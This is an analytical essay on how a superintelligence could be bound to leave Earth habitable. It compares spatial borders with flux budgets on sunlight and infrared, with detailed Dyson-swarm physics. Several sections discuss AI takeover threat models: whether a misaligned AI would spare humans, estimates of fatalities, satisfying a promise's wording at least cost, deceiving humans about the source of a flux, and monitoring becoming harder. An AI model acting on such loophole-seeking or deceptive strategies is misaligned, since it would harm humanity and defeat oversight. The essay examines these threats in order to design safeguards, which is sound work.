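# Guaranteeing humans a habitable Earth by limiting what reaches it: flux budgets compared with spatial borders

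## Background: guaranteeing a place or guaranteeing what reaches it

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Some people who take this possibility seriously have proposed that such an AI, or a civilisation of them, should leave humans a reserve, meaning a region or set of conditions that it promises not to take. In most versions the reserve is the Earth. The promise could set a spatial border, a surface that the AI may not cross. Or it could set a flux budget, which gives permitted ranges for what arrives at the Earth, such as sunlight, heat and radiation, wherever the source lies. No published treaty text of this kind seems to exist, although several laws already in force limit flows rather than entry.

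The choice matters because the Earth depends on sunlight, which can be blocked from far outside a border around the planet. Suppose the border is a sphere around the Earth a million kilometres in radius, well beyond the Moon. Shades near the orbit of Mercury would come no closer to the Earth than about 90 million kilometres, so they would never cross it. A disc about 85,000 kilometres across, held at that distance on the line between the Sun and the Earth, would hide one per cent of the Sun's face, and a disc ten times as wide would hide nearly all of it. (Figures given without a named source, here and below, come from plain geometry and arithmetic.) An object orbiting freely there crosses the line only once in about 116 days, so a lasting dimming would require either constant thrust to hold one shade in place or a great many shades spread around the orbit.

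### Terms and basic quantities

Flux is the amount of something that arrives per unit of area and time. The usual measure for sunlight is total solar irradiance, the power across all wavelengths that falls on one square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere. At the Earth's mean distance it is about 1,361 watts. The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight as wide as itself, about 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, which carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, this is 340 watts per square metre, of which the planet reflects roughly three tenths back to space. A shade that hid one per cent of the Sun would therefore cut what the Earth absorbs by about 2.4 watts per square metre. That is more than half the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide, which climate scientists put at a little under 4 watts per square metre.

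A flux budget sets a floor and a cap, the least and the most of a quantity that may arrive. Sunlight needs a floor to guard against shades and a cap to guard against mirrors, beams and waste heat, which is the infrared radiation that any machine using energy must finally give off. Because the Earth's orbit is slightly oval, irradiance varies naturally from about 1,408 watts per square metre in January to 1,317 in July. A floor of 1,350 would therefore put the other party in breach every July unless the text corrected for distance. A limit on the total also doesn't control the structure of the radiation, meaning how that total is spread over wavelength, time and direction. Infrared at 1,361 watts per square metre would satisfy a floor on the total but give plants no visible light.

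A state variable is a condition inside the reserve, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air or the temperature of the sea, as opposed to a flow into it. States can drift slowly while every flow stays within its limits. They can also change for reasons unrelated to the other party, as when humans burn coal. Humans would therefore need attribution, which means showing who or what caused a measured change. If sunlight fell by half a per cent, they would want to know whether a shade or the Sun was responsible. They would also want independent measurement, made and checked with instruments that the other party does not build, run or supply data to.

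### Proposals that reserve a place

The most developed treatment of the idea of a reserve is *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022), a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum and Owe imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow, and ask what humans should wish for. They answer that the genie should preserve the Earth, "plus some surrounding vicinity", for humans and other Earth life, and rearrange the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the greatest moral value. They defend this mainly as a compromise. The Milky Way has 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars and is one of about as many galaxies, so people who want preservation could have the whole solar system, or even the whole galaxy, and people who want optimisation would lose almost nothing. The arrangement is also a hedge, because the Earth would keep its value if the optimisation went wrong and filled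 the rest of the cosmos with something worthless. They concede in a footnote that this fails if the same mistake also destroys the boundary.

Baum and Owe leave the position of the boundary to later research. Its purpose is preservation, which on their account allows change but requires conditions to stay within some range. Their goal therefore concerns conditions inside the reserve, but they pursue it by drawing a boundary in space. This mismatch could become apparent early, because they expect optimisation to begin just outside the boundary, the nearest place available, which would put the heaviest industry in the solar system next to the reserve. The one flow they do consider is what arrives from beyond the solar system, mainly light. Apart from five interstellar probes, this is the only way life on Earth has interacted with that space, and they accept that their scheme might restrict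 astronomy.

One repair is to widen the border to enclose the Sun as well as the Earth. This rules out the shade at Mercury's orbit, and the loss is negligible on the scale of galaxies. But a civilisation just leaving the Earth has only one star within easy reach, and giving it up would mean forgoing 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, more than two billion times the power that the Earth intercepts. A forbidden corridor that followed the Earth around its orbit would sacrifice far less power and would keep out shades, but light from mirrors and waste heat could still reach the Earth from the sides.

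The roboticist Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, divided the world in a similar way three decades earlier. Biological humans keep the Earth and live off taxes on robot companies, while superintelligence grows elsewhere. Anyone who wants to exceed broad human bounds must give up legal standing as a human, including the right to live on Earth, in exchange for a severance payment and complete freedom in space. Some of his proposals go beyond a spatial border. The Moon might be off limits, especially to enterprises that would change its appearance, which would limit changes to what people see from the ground. The law built into robot companies includes "police clauses" that oblige them to suppress outlaws together, and these might widen into a planetary defence against dangerous activity in the solar system.

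Moravec described that activity in a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions. In his scenario, when a company fails, its research division in space keeps running unsupervised and becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Such machines would soon convert the local materials into more machines and run them on all available solar energy. Taken literally, that includes the light now on its way to the Earth, which the machines could take without landing here.

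In one scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, as summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running on computers) and superintelligences live together peacefully because everyone respects property rights. This arrangement relies on law more than on distance, but an owner's right to keep others out is still a small-scale border. It has the same weakness as a larger one, because a neighbour can ruin a plot of land without setting foot on it. A reserve could also meet every physical condition in its charter and still be a miserable place to live. In another scenario on Conn's list, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans who feel like zoo animals.

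A border still has advantages. Anyone can understand it, and a single foreign machine inside it is a breach, so nobody has to argue about averages or natural variation. Its most important advantage is that it forbids every entry, including kinds nobody thought to list, whereas a flux budget permits whatever its drafters forgot. Some harmful arrivals, such as a microbe or a persuasive message, carry so little energy that no limit in watts would exclude them. A border forbids the microbe, but it forbids a radio message only if radiation counts as crossing. In that case sunlight needs an exemption, and the border starts to become a flux budget.

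### Measuring outcomes instead of reading minds

Humans would need a way to tell whether the AI was keeping its word. They might try to read its reasoning and judge its intentions. Developers already do something like this, using one AI to review another's actions and written plans. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

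A superintelligence would presumably be even harder to read. Sunlight is easier to check. Humans can detect a weakening of the noon Sun with an instrument they build and control, whatever the AI intends and even if they don't understand its plan for the shade. But they can't detect a shade still under construction by checking whether sunlight has fallen below a guaranteed minimum. A guarantee based on outcomes therefore works best for harms that humans can detect while they are small and reversible.

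It also has a limit that more careful measurement would not remove. Baum and Owe mention in passing that the Earth might already lie inside a preserve designed to hide an optimised cosmos from its inhabitants. People in such a preserve could still verify how much energy reaches them, because energy that warms the sea is real whatever its origin, but they could be quite wrong about where it came from. Attributing a flux is much harder than measuring it when another party wants to deceive.

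### Whether an AI would spare the sunlight at all

All of this assumes that the AI has some reason to keep a promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, argues that the tiny size of the sacrifice is not a reason. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines an AI that wants to capture all of the Sun's output, usually pictured as using a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors orbiting a star. Leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce the energy it captures by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is the area of the Earth's disc, πr², divided by the area of the sphere over which sunlight has spread by the time it reaches the Earth, 4πd², where r is the Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres). Yudkowsky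 compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, since being able to afford it easily gives Arnault no reason to pay.

Humans could not count on buying the light either. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, but it assumes that both continue to exist. To buy sunlight, humans would have to use it to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with the same light, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work did not always cover the cost of feeding them. Letting Earth's sunlight through would also take somewhat more than giving up that fraction of the Sun's output. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement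 to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that someone would have to keep the gap in the collectors aligned with the moving Earth and aim the collectors' infrared away from the planet.

Yudkowsky directs this argument at people who think the size of the solar system will keep humans safe, and it succeeds against them, but it leaves open whether an AI might care slightly about humans. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised that possibility earlier, in the discussion under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for keeping humans alive would be enough to spare them, and Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that a mind formed by a messy process would lack one. A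 trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humans spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives its growing more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the goals its makers intend. An AI that cared about something roughly like humans might also build an improved copy and not preserve the originals.

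An AI might also spare humans for reasons other than kindness. Carl Shulman, another participant in that discussion, mentioned the value of humans for trade and science, and an AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond to what it did. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay developed this into an argument from reputation, in which an AI that may one day meet its equals could spare its makers as an easy way to show that it does not betray those who helped it. Another commenter replied that humans would be like rocks to a superintelligence, and that breaking rocks does not harm anyone's reputation as a negotiator. The argument also depends on beings that no one has observed. A simpler reply to the essay, in the same comments, is that humans would be asking to keep what they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. That seems right about people like Arnault, but it proves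 little about an AI.

Ryan Greenblatt puts rough numbers on the dispute in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, and Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. That motive could still fail if an impatient AI counted a month's delay as a heavy loss, if several AIs racing for resources were each afraid to hold back alone, or if such a low priority never got done. Allowing for such cases, Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive exists and suffices at around 70 per cent, and still expects about half of all living people to die, from all causes together, if misaligned AIs take over. These are guesses about something with no precedent. One reader who broadly accepted the argument put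 the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

For anyone drafting a guarantee, how the outcomes in those notes rank by resources needed matters more than their probabilities. Keeping humans alive in a shelter while the oceans boil takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth of the AI's resources. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. An AI with a weak motive to honour a promise would look for the way to satisfy its wording that uses the fewest resources, so a promise that humans will survive protects them far less than a guaranteed minimum of sunlight.

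Good wording might help with the race that worries Greenblatt, because if AIs would hold back only when their rivals did, they would need terms that each of them could check. But wording cannot do much more than that. Neither a border nor a flux budget would restrain an AI that does not care, gains nothing by keeping the bargain and fears no enforcer. The discussion below therefore assumes that some motive or enforcement exists, and covers what the guarantee should contain.

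Four questions apply to every case, whether it is an engineering proposal or an existing law:

- What does it limit? A border limits entry. Other instruments limit a flow, or a state inside the reserve.
- Who can measure that quantity, and can humans do it independently? Large machines near the Earth are within reach of human telescopes and radar. Very small ones may not be.
- What harm could a party still do while keeping to the letter? For a border around the Earth, the shade at Mercury's orbit is enough of an answer.
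- What happens on a breach? Someone has to attribute the change, and a remedy has to take effect before the damage is past repair. Moravec's police clauses are the nearest thing to an answer in the proposals above.

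## A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun

A single shade near Mercury's orbit could dim the Earth's sunlight without crossing a border around the planet. A civilisation that wanted the Sun's energy would have reason to build something far larger, a Dyson swarm. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for stars that civilisations had surrounded with artificial structures. When some readers pictured a solid shell, Dyson replied that a shell would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, as the astronomer Jason Wright (2020) recounts in *Dyson Spheres*. One reason a shell fails, Wright explains, is that a star exerts no net gravitational pull on a sphere that surrounds it, so nothing would stop the shell from drifting until it hit the star.

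Humans are nowhere near building either. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that the solar panels humans have placed in Earth orbit cover very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre, enough to block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light. But a superintelligence might be able to do it. The forum thread *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* was about how badly off the Earth would be if a "moderately 'nice'" AI left it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into a Dyson sphere. One commenter answered that an AI that nice could probably redirect some sunlight to the Earth at little loss to itself. That may be true, but a gap in the swarm would not be enough to keep the Earth habitable.

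### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the most detailed construction schedule. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could launch probes to every galaxy within reach, which they estimate would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. To collect that energy, they propose a swarm of large, light mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. The collectors would be made from Mercury's material and orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, 57.9 million kilometres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius (an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres), comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the actual collectors to be a much thinner film on a network of struts.

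Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power and that a tenth of this power is used to launch rock off the planet. Sunlight at that distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first panels would supply 3 gigawatts and lift about 34 kilograms a second. Half the rock is suitable for collectors, which take five years to make and move into orbit. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. The collecting area grows in five-year steps at first but soon grows exponentially, and these assumptions imply a factor of about 2.7 a year. In the simulation, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

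The Earth would lose its sunlight even later than these dates suggest, because of the five-year delay. Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about what the Sun emits in 80 minutes. Collectors covering only one per cent of the sphere could supply that in five and a half months, even if just a thirtieth of the sunlight they caught went into lifting rock. So when the last of Mercury had been lifted into space, the collectors in place might still block only about one per cent of the Sun's light. The material for the other 99 per cent would already be in space, and most of it would move into position over the next five years.

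This is a problem for a guarantee written as a minimum of sunlight. If the text allowed a loss of one per cent, humans could first prove a breach at about the time Mercury disappeared. They could have seen Mercury shrinking through any telescope long before then, but they would have had no grounds for complaint, because mining Mercury does not break a promise about sunlight.

The last phase of the schedule is probably too fast. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about how to cool the planet's core, and a rough calculation suggests that heat is a problem everywhere on Mercury. Lifting most of the planet away in four years would take an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts. On their assumptions, nine times as much would go into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or be lost to inefficiency. If all of that became heat on Mercury, each square metre of its surface would have to radiate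 1.7 billion watts, more than 25 times what the surface of the Sun gives off. Most of the processing would therefore have to happen in space, or the last phase would take much longer than four years. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to such doubts that the details matter little, because exponential growth finishes the job in a small number of cycles as long as the feedback works. That is a fair argument that a swarm is possible, but it is less useful for estimating how much warning humans would get.

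### How large the gap must be

Yudkowsky's price for leaving the Earth a hole, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, is right for the light the Earth receives, but a hole of that relative size would not deliver it, because the Sun is a disc and not a point. (The corrected figures that follow are original calculations.)

If the Sun were a point, the hole would need to be about 4,900 kilometres wide, or 0.387 times the Earth's width, because Mercury is 0.387 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. But the Sun is 1.39 million kilometres across, so a hole that small would act like a pinhole camera and cast an image of the Sun about 2.2 million kilometres wide onto the space around the Earth. The right amount of power would pass through the hole, but the Earth, 12,742 kilometres wide, would catch only a thirty-thousandth of it, and noon would be about as bright as late dusk.

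For full sunlight, every straight line from any point on the Sun's face to any point on the Earth has to be clear. Together these lines fill a cone that narrows from the width of the Sun to the width of the Earth. At Mercury's distance its width is

1,391,000 × 0.613 + 12,742 × 0.387 ≈ 853,000 + 5,000 = 858,000 kilometres.

A circle that wide has an area of 5.8 × 10¹⁷ square metres. That is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere's 4.21 × 10²² square metres, or about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's fraction.

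This gap has to move as the Earth goes round the Sun, or the swarm has to leave open the whole ring that the cone passes through in a year. That ring would take up 0.74 per cent of the sphere's surface, because a narrow band around the middle of a sphere covers a share equal to its width divided by the sphere's diameter (858,000 / 115,800,000).

| Opening in a swarm at Mercury's distance | Width (km) | Share of the Sun's output given up | Share of normal sunlight reaching the Earth |
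|---|---|---|---|
| Moving hole, sized for a point Sun | 4,900 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003% |
| Year-round ring, sized for a point Sun | 4,900 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| Moving hole, sized for the real Sun | 858,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| Year-round ring, sized for the real Sun | 858,000 | 0.74% | 100% |

Almost all the light that passed through the full-sized moving hole would miss the Earth. An AI could recover most of it with collectors outside the cone, where they would block none of the light on its way to the Earth. A second layer nine tenths of the way from the Sun to the Earth, where the cone is only about 150,000 kilometres wide, would reduce the loss from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output to about 8 × 10⁻⁸. More layers would bring the loss closer to Yudkowsky's figure, which is the lowest possible. He compares that figure to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's fortune; the equivalent would be about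 $2.3 million with one layer and $13,000 with two.

The share of the sphere that must be left open also depends on how far the swarm is from the Sun. Wright finds that for most purposes the best use of a given mass of material is a very small, hot swarm close to the star. At 10 million kilometres from the Sun, the moving hole would be 1.3 million kilometres wide and take up a tenth of a per cent of the sphere, and the year-round ring would take up 6.5 per cent. A civilisation short of building material would have a stronger reason to resist the term, or to offer a smaller hole, which a guarantee that promised only "a gap for the Earth" would permit.

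### Keeping the gap open

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that even a gap of the right size would be hard to keep in place, because objects closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. At Mercury's distance, a collector on a circular orbit travels at about 48 kilometres a second, while the line from the Sun to the Earth moves at only 11.5. A collector orbiting in the same plane as the Earth would therefore overtake the gap at about 36 kilometres a second and take six and a half hours to cross it.

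The ring doesn't avoid this problem, even though it stays put while the Earth moves, because a swarm of freely orbiting collectors at this distance can't leave it empty. A free orbit around the Sun always lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so it must cross the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on each circuit. A collector could stay to one side of that plane only by using constant thrust or by hovering on the pressure of sunlight. Hovering requires a reflector lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre, and even the thinnest film that Armstrong and Sandberg mention, a thousandth of a millimetre of iron, weighs about 8.

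A more practical method would be for each collector to turn edge-on to the Sun while it crossed the cone, like the slats of a blind. The collectors could then follow any orbit, but the Earth's daylight would depend on a very large number of machines turning correctly, at the right times, for as long as humans wanted to live there. A collector that lost control while facing the Sun would keep blocking light, so neglect would be enough to darken the Earth. Under the simplest version of the rule, every collector would turn edge-on whenever it came near the plane of the Earth's orbit, wherever the Earth was. This would give up the full 0.74 per cent, but no collector would need to track the Earth's position, and humans could check the rule by watching any part of the ring in view.

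A gap that fits the Earth exactly would still change the sky. The Moon would lose about a fifth of its light at first and last quarter, when it is farthest from the line between the Sun and the Earth. Venus, Mars and Jupiter would go dark except when they passed behind the Earth's gap. Whoever drafts the term would have to decide whether to promise humans sunlight or the familiar sky. The familiar sky is closer to what Moravec wanted when he suggested protecting the appearance of the Moon.

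### The heat the collectors give off

A swarm gives off about as much energy in waste heat as it collects in sunlight. Wright stresses that in a steady state it must radiate away all the energy it receives, except any it sends out of the system in another form, such as a radio beam.

The rule that connects heat and temperature is σT⁴, the power that a black surface radiates per square metre. T is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A surface settles at the temperature at which σT⁴ equals the power it absorbs. A closed swarm at Mercury's distance would have to send 9,100 watts outwards through each square metre, so

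T = (9,100 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ ≈ 633 kelvins, or 360°C.

At that temperature almost all the radiation is infrared, peaking at a wavelength of about 4.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A larger swarm would be cooler. In *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026), which works through examples around small, faint stars, the temperature falls with the square root of the radius, while the total power given off stays equal to the star's. So moving the collectors outwards from Mercury's distance would not reduce the heat reaching the Earth, as long as they stayed inside the Earth's orbit.

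A closed swarm that radiates its heat evenly in all directions would still deliver 1,361 watts to each square metre facing it at the Earth's distance, as the Sun does now. From the Earth, the swarm would be an invisible warm disc 45 degrees across. Less than a ten-billionth of its radiation would be visible light, so the day sky would be as dark as the night sky and photosynthesis would stop, even though the total radiation would still meet any minimum set for it.

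The table divides that total into bands, in watts per square metre on a surface facing the source. It treats the swarm as a black body at 633 kelvins.

| Wavelength | Sunlight now | Closed swarm | Swarm with a full-sized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet (below 0.4 micrometres) | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Visible (0.4 to 0.7) | 530 | 0 | 530 |
| Near infrared (0.7 to 4) | 710 | 230 | 940 |
| Thermal infrared (above 4) | 10 | 1,130 | 1,140 |
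| Total | 1,360 | 1,360 | 2,720 |

The same formula gives the Earth's effective temperature, the temperature at which a black sphere would radiate as much as the planet absorbs. Today the Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre, averaged over its surface, which corresponds to 255 kelvins. Behind a closed swarm it would receive an average of 340 watts per square metre of infrared. If it absorbed all of this, its effective temperature would rise to 278 kelvins, or 5°C. Descriptions of the Earth freezing solid behind a finished swarm omit this infrared heat.

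The Earth's surface today is about 33 kelvins warmer than its effective temperature of 255 kelvins, because the air lets most sunlight through but traps much of the heat rising from below. The swarm would raise the effective temperature to 278 kelvins, but the surface would not be the same 33 kelvins warmer than that, because the swarm's infrared would warm the upper air directly and less of it would reach the ground. The calculation assumes that the swarm aims none of its heat away from the Earth and exports no energy. If a third of the Sun's output left the solar system, for example to launch Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, the Earth's effective temperature would be about 251 kelvins, close to today's. A guarantee that specified only the planet's temperature could then be more or less met even though the Earth was dark and life on it was dying.

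Adding the gap in the swarm would restore daylight but not a habitable climate. The Earth would absorb its usual 238 watts per square metre of sunlight plus 340 of infrared. This total of 578 would give it an effective temperature of 318 kelvins, or 45°C, before any greenhouse effect. Planetary scientists estimate that a moist atmosphere like the Earth's can shed only about 300 watts per square metre before the oceans start to evaporate without limit. The Earth would absorb far more than that, although the comparison is rough because heat absorbed high in the air escapes more easily than heat absorbed at the ground.

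Even a thin swarm would warm the Earth. Suppose collectors spread evenly in all directions around the Sun blocked one per cent of its light. The Earth would absorb 2.4 watts per square metre less sunlight but receive 3.4 watts per square metre more infrared from the collectors. It would gain about 1 watt per square metre overall, because it reflects much of the sunlight that reaches it but hardly any thermal infrared. People measuring only temperature would detect the warming but miss the loss of sunlight.

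A cooperative AI could avoid most of this by aiming the heat away from the Earth. A flat radiator emits almost no heat edge-on, and a shiny surface radiates far less than a black one at the same temperature. But about 31 per cent of the swarm faces the Earth at any moment, and each collector in that part would have to turn its black side away from the Earth and keep adjusting as it moved round the Sun. If the AI stopped making these adjustments, it could make the Earth uninhabitable without building anything new or crossing any border.

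### Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit

Collectors outside the Earth's orbit avoid the problem of the gap because they never come between the Earth and the Sun. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the physicist Ian Marius Peters calculated how a sphere of solar cells would affect the Earth and concluded that only one larger than the Earth's orbit could let life continue while keeping the cells cool enough to work well. Smaller spheres either become too hot to be efficient or take too much of the Earth's sunlight, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

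Peters's model balances the radiation that the cells absorb against the radiation they emit. Solar cells lose efficiency as they heat up, and semiconductors radiate poorly, so Peters adds a black outer layer to radiate the heat away. According to pv magazine's report on the paper, a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would run at around 400 kelvins and could convert at most 25 per cent of the sunlight into electricity. The simple formula above gives a similar temperature, 394 kelvins.

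If a complete sphere of collectors enclosed the Earth's orbit, the Earth would still receive all its sunlight, but the inside of the sphere would also heat it with infrared from every direction, day and night. Universe Today reports that Peters puts the warming at 140 kelvins. The amount depends heavily on the sphere's size. For a perfectly black sphere, the σT⁴ rule gives about 155 kelvins just outside the Earth's orbit and about 57 at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so 140 fits a sphere only slightly larger than the orbit. Any of these increases would end most life on Earth. Yet the sphere would not violate a minimum on sunlight in any band of wavelengths, and its nearest collector could be millions of kilometres away.

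Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond the orbit of Mars, with solar cells covering 22 per cent of its surface. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about two fifths of the mass of Mercury, and would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity. That is 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, about 90 million times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Peters estimates that the sphere would warm the Earth by less than 3 kelvins, but still thinks the Earth would need some system of planetary temperature control.

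The low figure seems to depend on sending the heat outwards. If the cells radiated equally from both faces, the same arrangement would warm the Earth by 7 or 8 kelvins. Two swarms with the same number of collectors on the same orbits could therefore differ by several degrees in their effect on the Earth because of a coating. A limit on the infrared reaching the Earth would account for this difference, but a limit on where collectors may go or how many there may be would not.

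pv magazine quotes Peters as saying that 3 kelvins is about the warming humans are already heading for by themselves. This is a worry for anyone drafting a limit on temperature, because an AI could build the partial sphere and blame human emissions for the warming, and temperature readings alone would not settle the dispute. Infrared measurements would, because carbon dioxide in the air does not brighten the sky beyond Mars.

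### Floors by wavelength and a cap on infrared

The guarantee therefore needs a floor on the flux in each band of wavelengths and a separate cap on infrared. The floors rule out the closed swarm and the pinhole, and the cap rules out the oven and the full gap with unaimed heat.

The bands have to be narrower than those in the table. An AI could meet a floor of 530 watts per square metre of visible light with lamps of a single green wavelength, which would deprive plants of the red and blue light they use to time their growth. Dividing visible light into ten bands would leave less room for this, and a hundred would leave less still. The extra bands would mostly make more work for the humans who monitor them, because an AI that leaves the Sun alone meets every band's requirement without effort.

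The cap also has to cover heat from the whole sky. Heat from a swarm at Mercury's distance would come from a patch of sky 45 degrees across, and heat from a sphere outside the Earth's orbit would come from every direction, so an instrument pointed only at the Sun's face would record very little of either. Humans would have to take the measurements above the atmosphere, because warm air radiates at the same wavelengths.

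Measuring infrared would give better warning of a swarm than measuring the loss of sunlight. The Earth receives only about 13 watts per square metre from the Sun at wavelengths above 4 micrometres. A swarm that blocked one per cent of the Sun's light would roughly double this, unless it aimed its heat elsewhere. Wright reports the same contrast in the search for swarms around other stars, where the extra infrared is many times larger than the loss of starlight unless the swarm is nearly complete. At the growth rate implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a hundredfold gain in sensitivity would add four to five years of notice. An AI that wanted to hide the swarm could aim the heat away from the Earth, which would also protect the Earth from that heat.

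Infrared could not automatically be attributed to collectors, because dust also absorbs light and gives it off as heat. Dyson warned that infrared from a star "would not by itself imply" that anyone had built anything, and astronomers who followed up the four best candidates from one survey of the whole sky concluded that all were probably distant red giants, which are old, swollen stars. Identifying the source would be much easier around the Sun than around another star, since telescopes could look at it directly. But if the collectors were very small, as the pieces of a swarm might be, they could be hard to tell from the dust of a collision between asteroids.

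The cap also needs to count heat released inside the reserve. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the growth of computing should stay below a ceiling on the heat the Earth can get rid of, and they favour moving data centres into a "thermal quarantine zone" in space. They don't quantify the ceiling, and the danger they describe is not close. All human energy use, about 20 terawatts, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and it would have to grow about 25 times to reach one watt. But a superintelligence allowed to run machines on the Earth might reach that level quickly, and a cap only on what arrives from outside would not stop it. Moving machines into space also protects the Earth only while they are few or send their heat elsewhere.

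Suppose the guarantee capped added heat at 1 watt per square metre, averaged over the globe. That is about a quarter of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. An AI with collectors inside the Earth's orbit that respected the gap but did not aim its heat could use about 0.3 per cent of the Sun's output, more than six million times the power that the Earth intercepts. To use more, it would have to turn its radiators away from the Earth.

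## Mirrors and shades in Earth orbit

Reflect Orbital, a Californian start-up, wants to sell sunlight after dark by reflecting it from orbit to particular places on Earth. Its first satellite, Eärendil-1, weighs 142 kilograms and would unfold a steerable thin-film mirror, 18 metres on a side, at a height of about 625 kilometres. The company aims to have 1,000 satellites in orbit in 2028, 5,000 in 2030 and 50,000 by 2035, with larger mirrors in each generation, according to *DarkSky and allies ask the FCC to reverse its approval* (2026), a statement by DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution.

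Even the full fleet would add too little light to measurably change the planet's yearly average, but the light would be obvious to anyone standing under a beam. The case therefore tests whether a flux budget that limits only totals can work.

### A mirror licensed as a radio station

On 9 July 2026 the Space Bureau of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses the radio links of US satellites, approved the mirror satellite Eärendil-1. More than 1,800 people had sent letters, and the American Astronomical Society had petitioned against the licence. In the *Order and Authorization* (2026), the Bureau decided that its authority covers radio interference and orbital debris, but not sunlight reflected by a mirror. The licence therefore limits the radio power reaching the ground in one band but not the visible light, which carries far more power.

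The Bureau also considered the objections on their merits, in case it did have the authority, and rejected them. It judged Eärendil-1 alone and called harms from tens of thousands of mirrors hypothetical, since the company had applied for only one. Any later application would get its own review. That is ordinary legal practice, but a regulator who considers only whether the next satellite does significant damage could approve a very large fleet one satellite at a time. The company has not committed to a maximum either. In its *Consolidated Opposition and Reply* (2026), it told the FCC that the test would inform "the limits (if any)" on the size of a future constellation.

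The International Astronomical Union (IAU) had asked for specific conditions, including a ban on pointing the beam within 160 kilometres of listed observatories. The Bureau declined, saying the company had already promised to coordinate with astronomers. The licence binds the company to that promise, but the duty to coordinate sets no numerical limit, so astronomers could not prove a breach by measuring the light.

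The dispute over eye safety shows why the direction of light matters as well as its amount. DarkSky submitted a technical report finding that the reflected light could injure an eye in a fraction of a second. The company replied that harm would require looking straight at the satellite through a telescope more than 12 inches wide. A rough calculation supports the company for this mirror. A dark-adapted pupil would take in about 0.4 microwatts from the beam, which is harmless, while a 12-inch telescope would gather about 0.7 milliwatts, close to the usual one-milliwatt limit for laser pointers. The light on the ground would be more than 100,000 times weaker than sunshine, but each patch of the mirror would look almost as bright as an equal-sized patch of the Sun.

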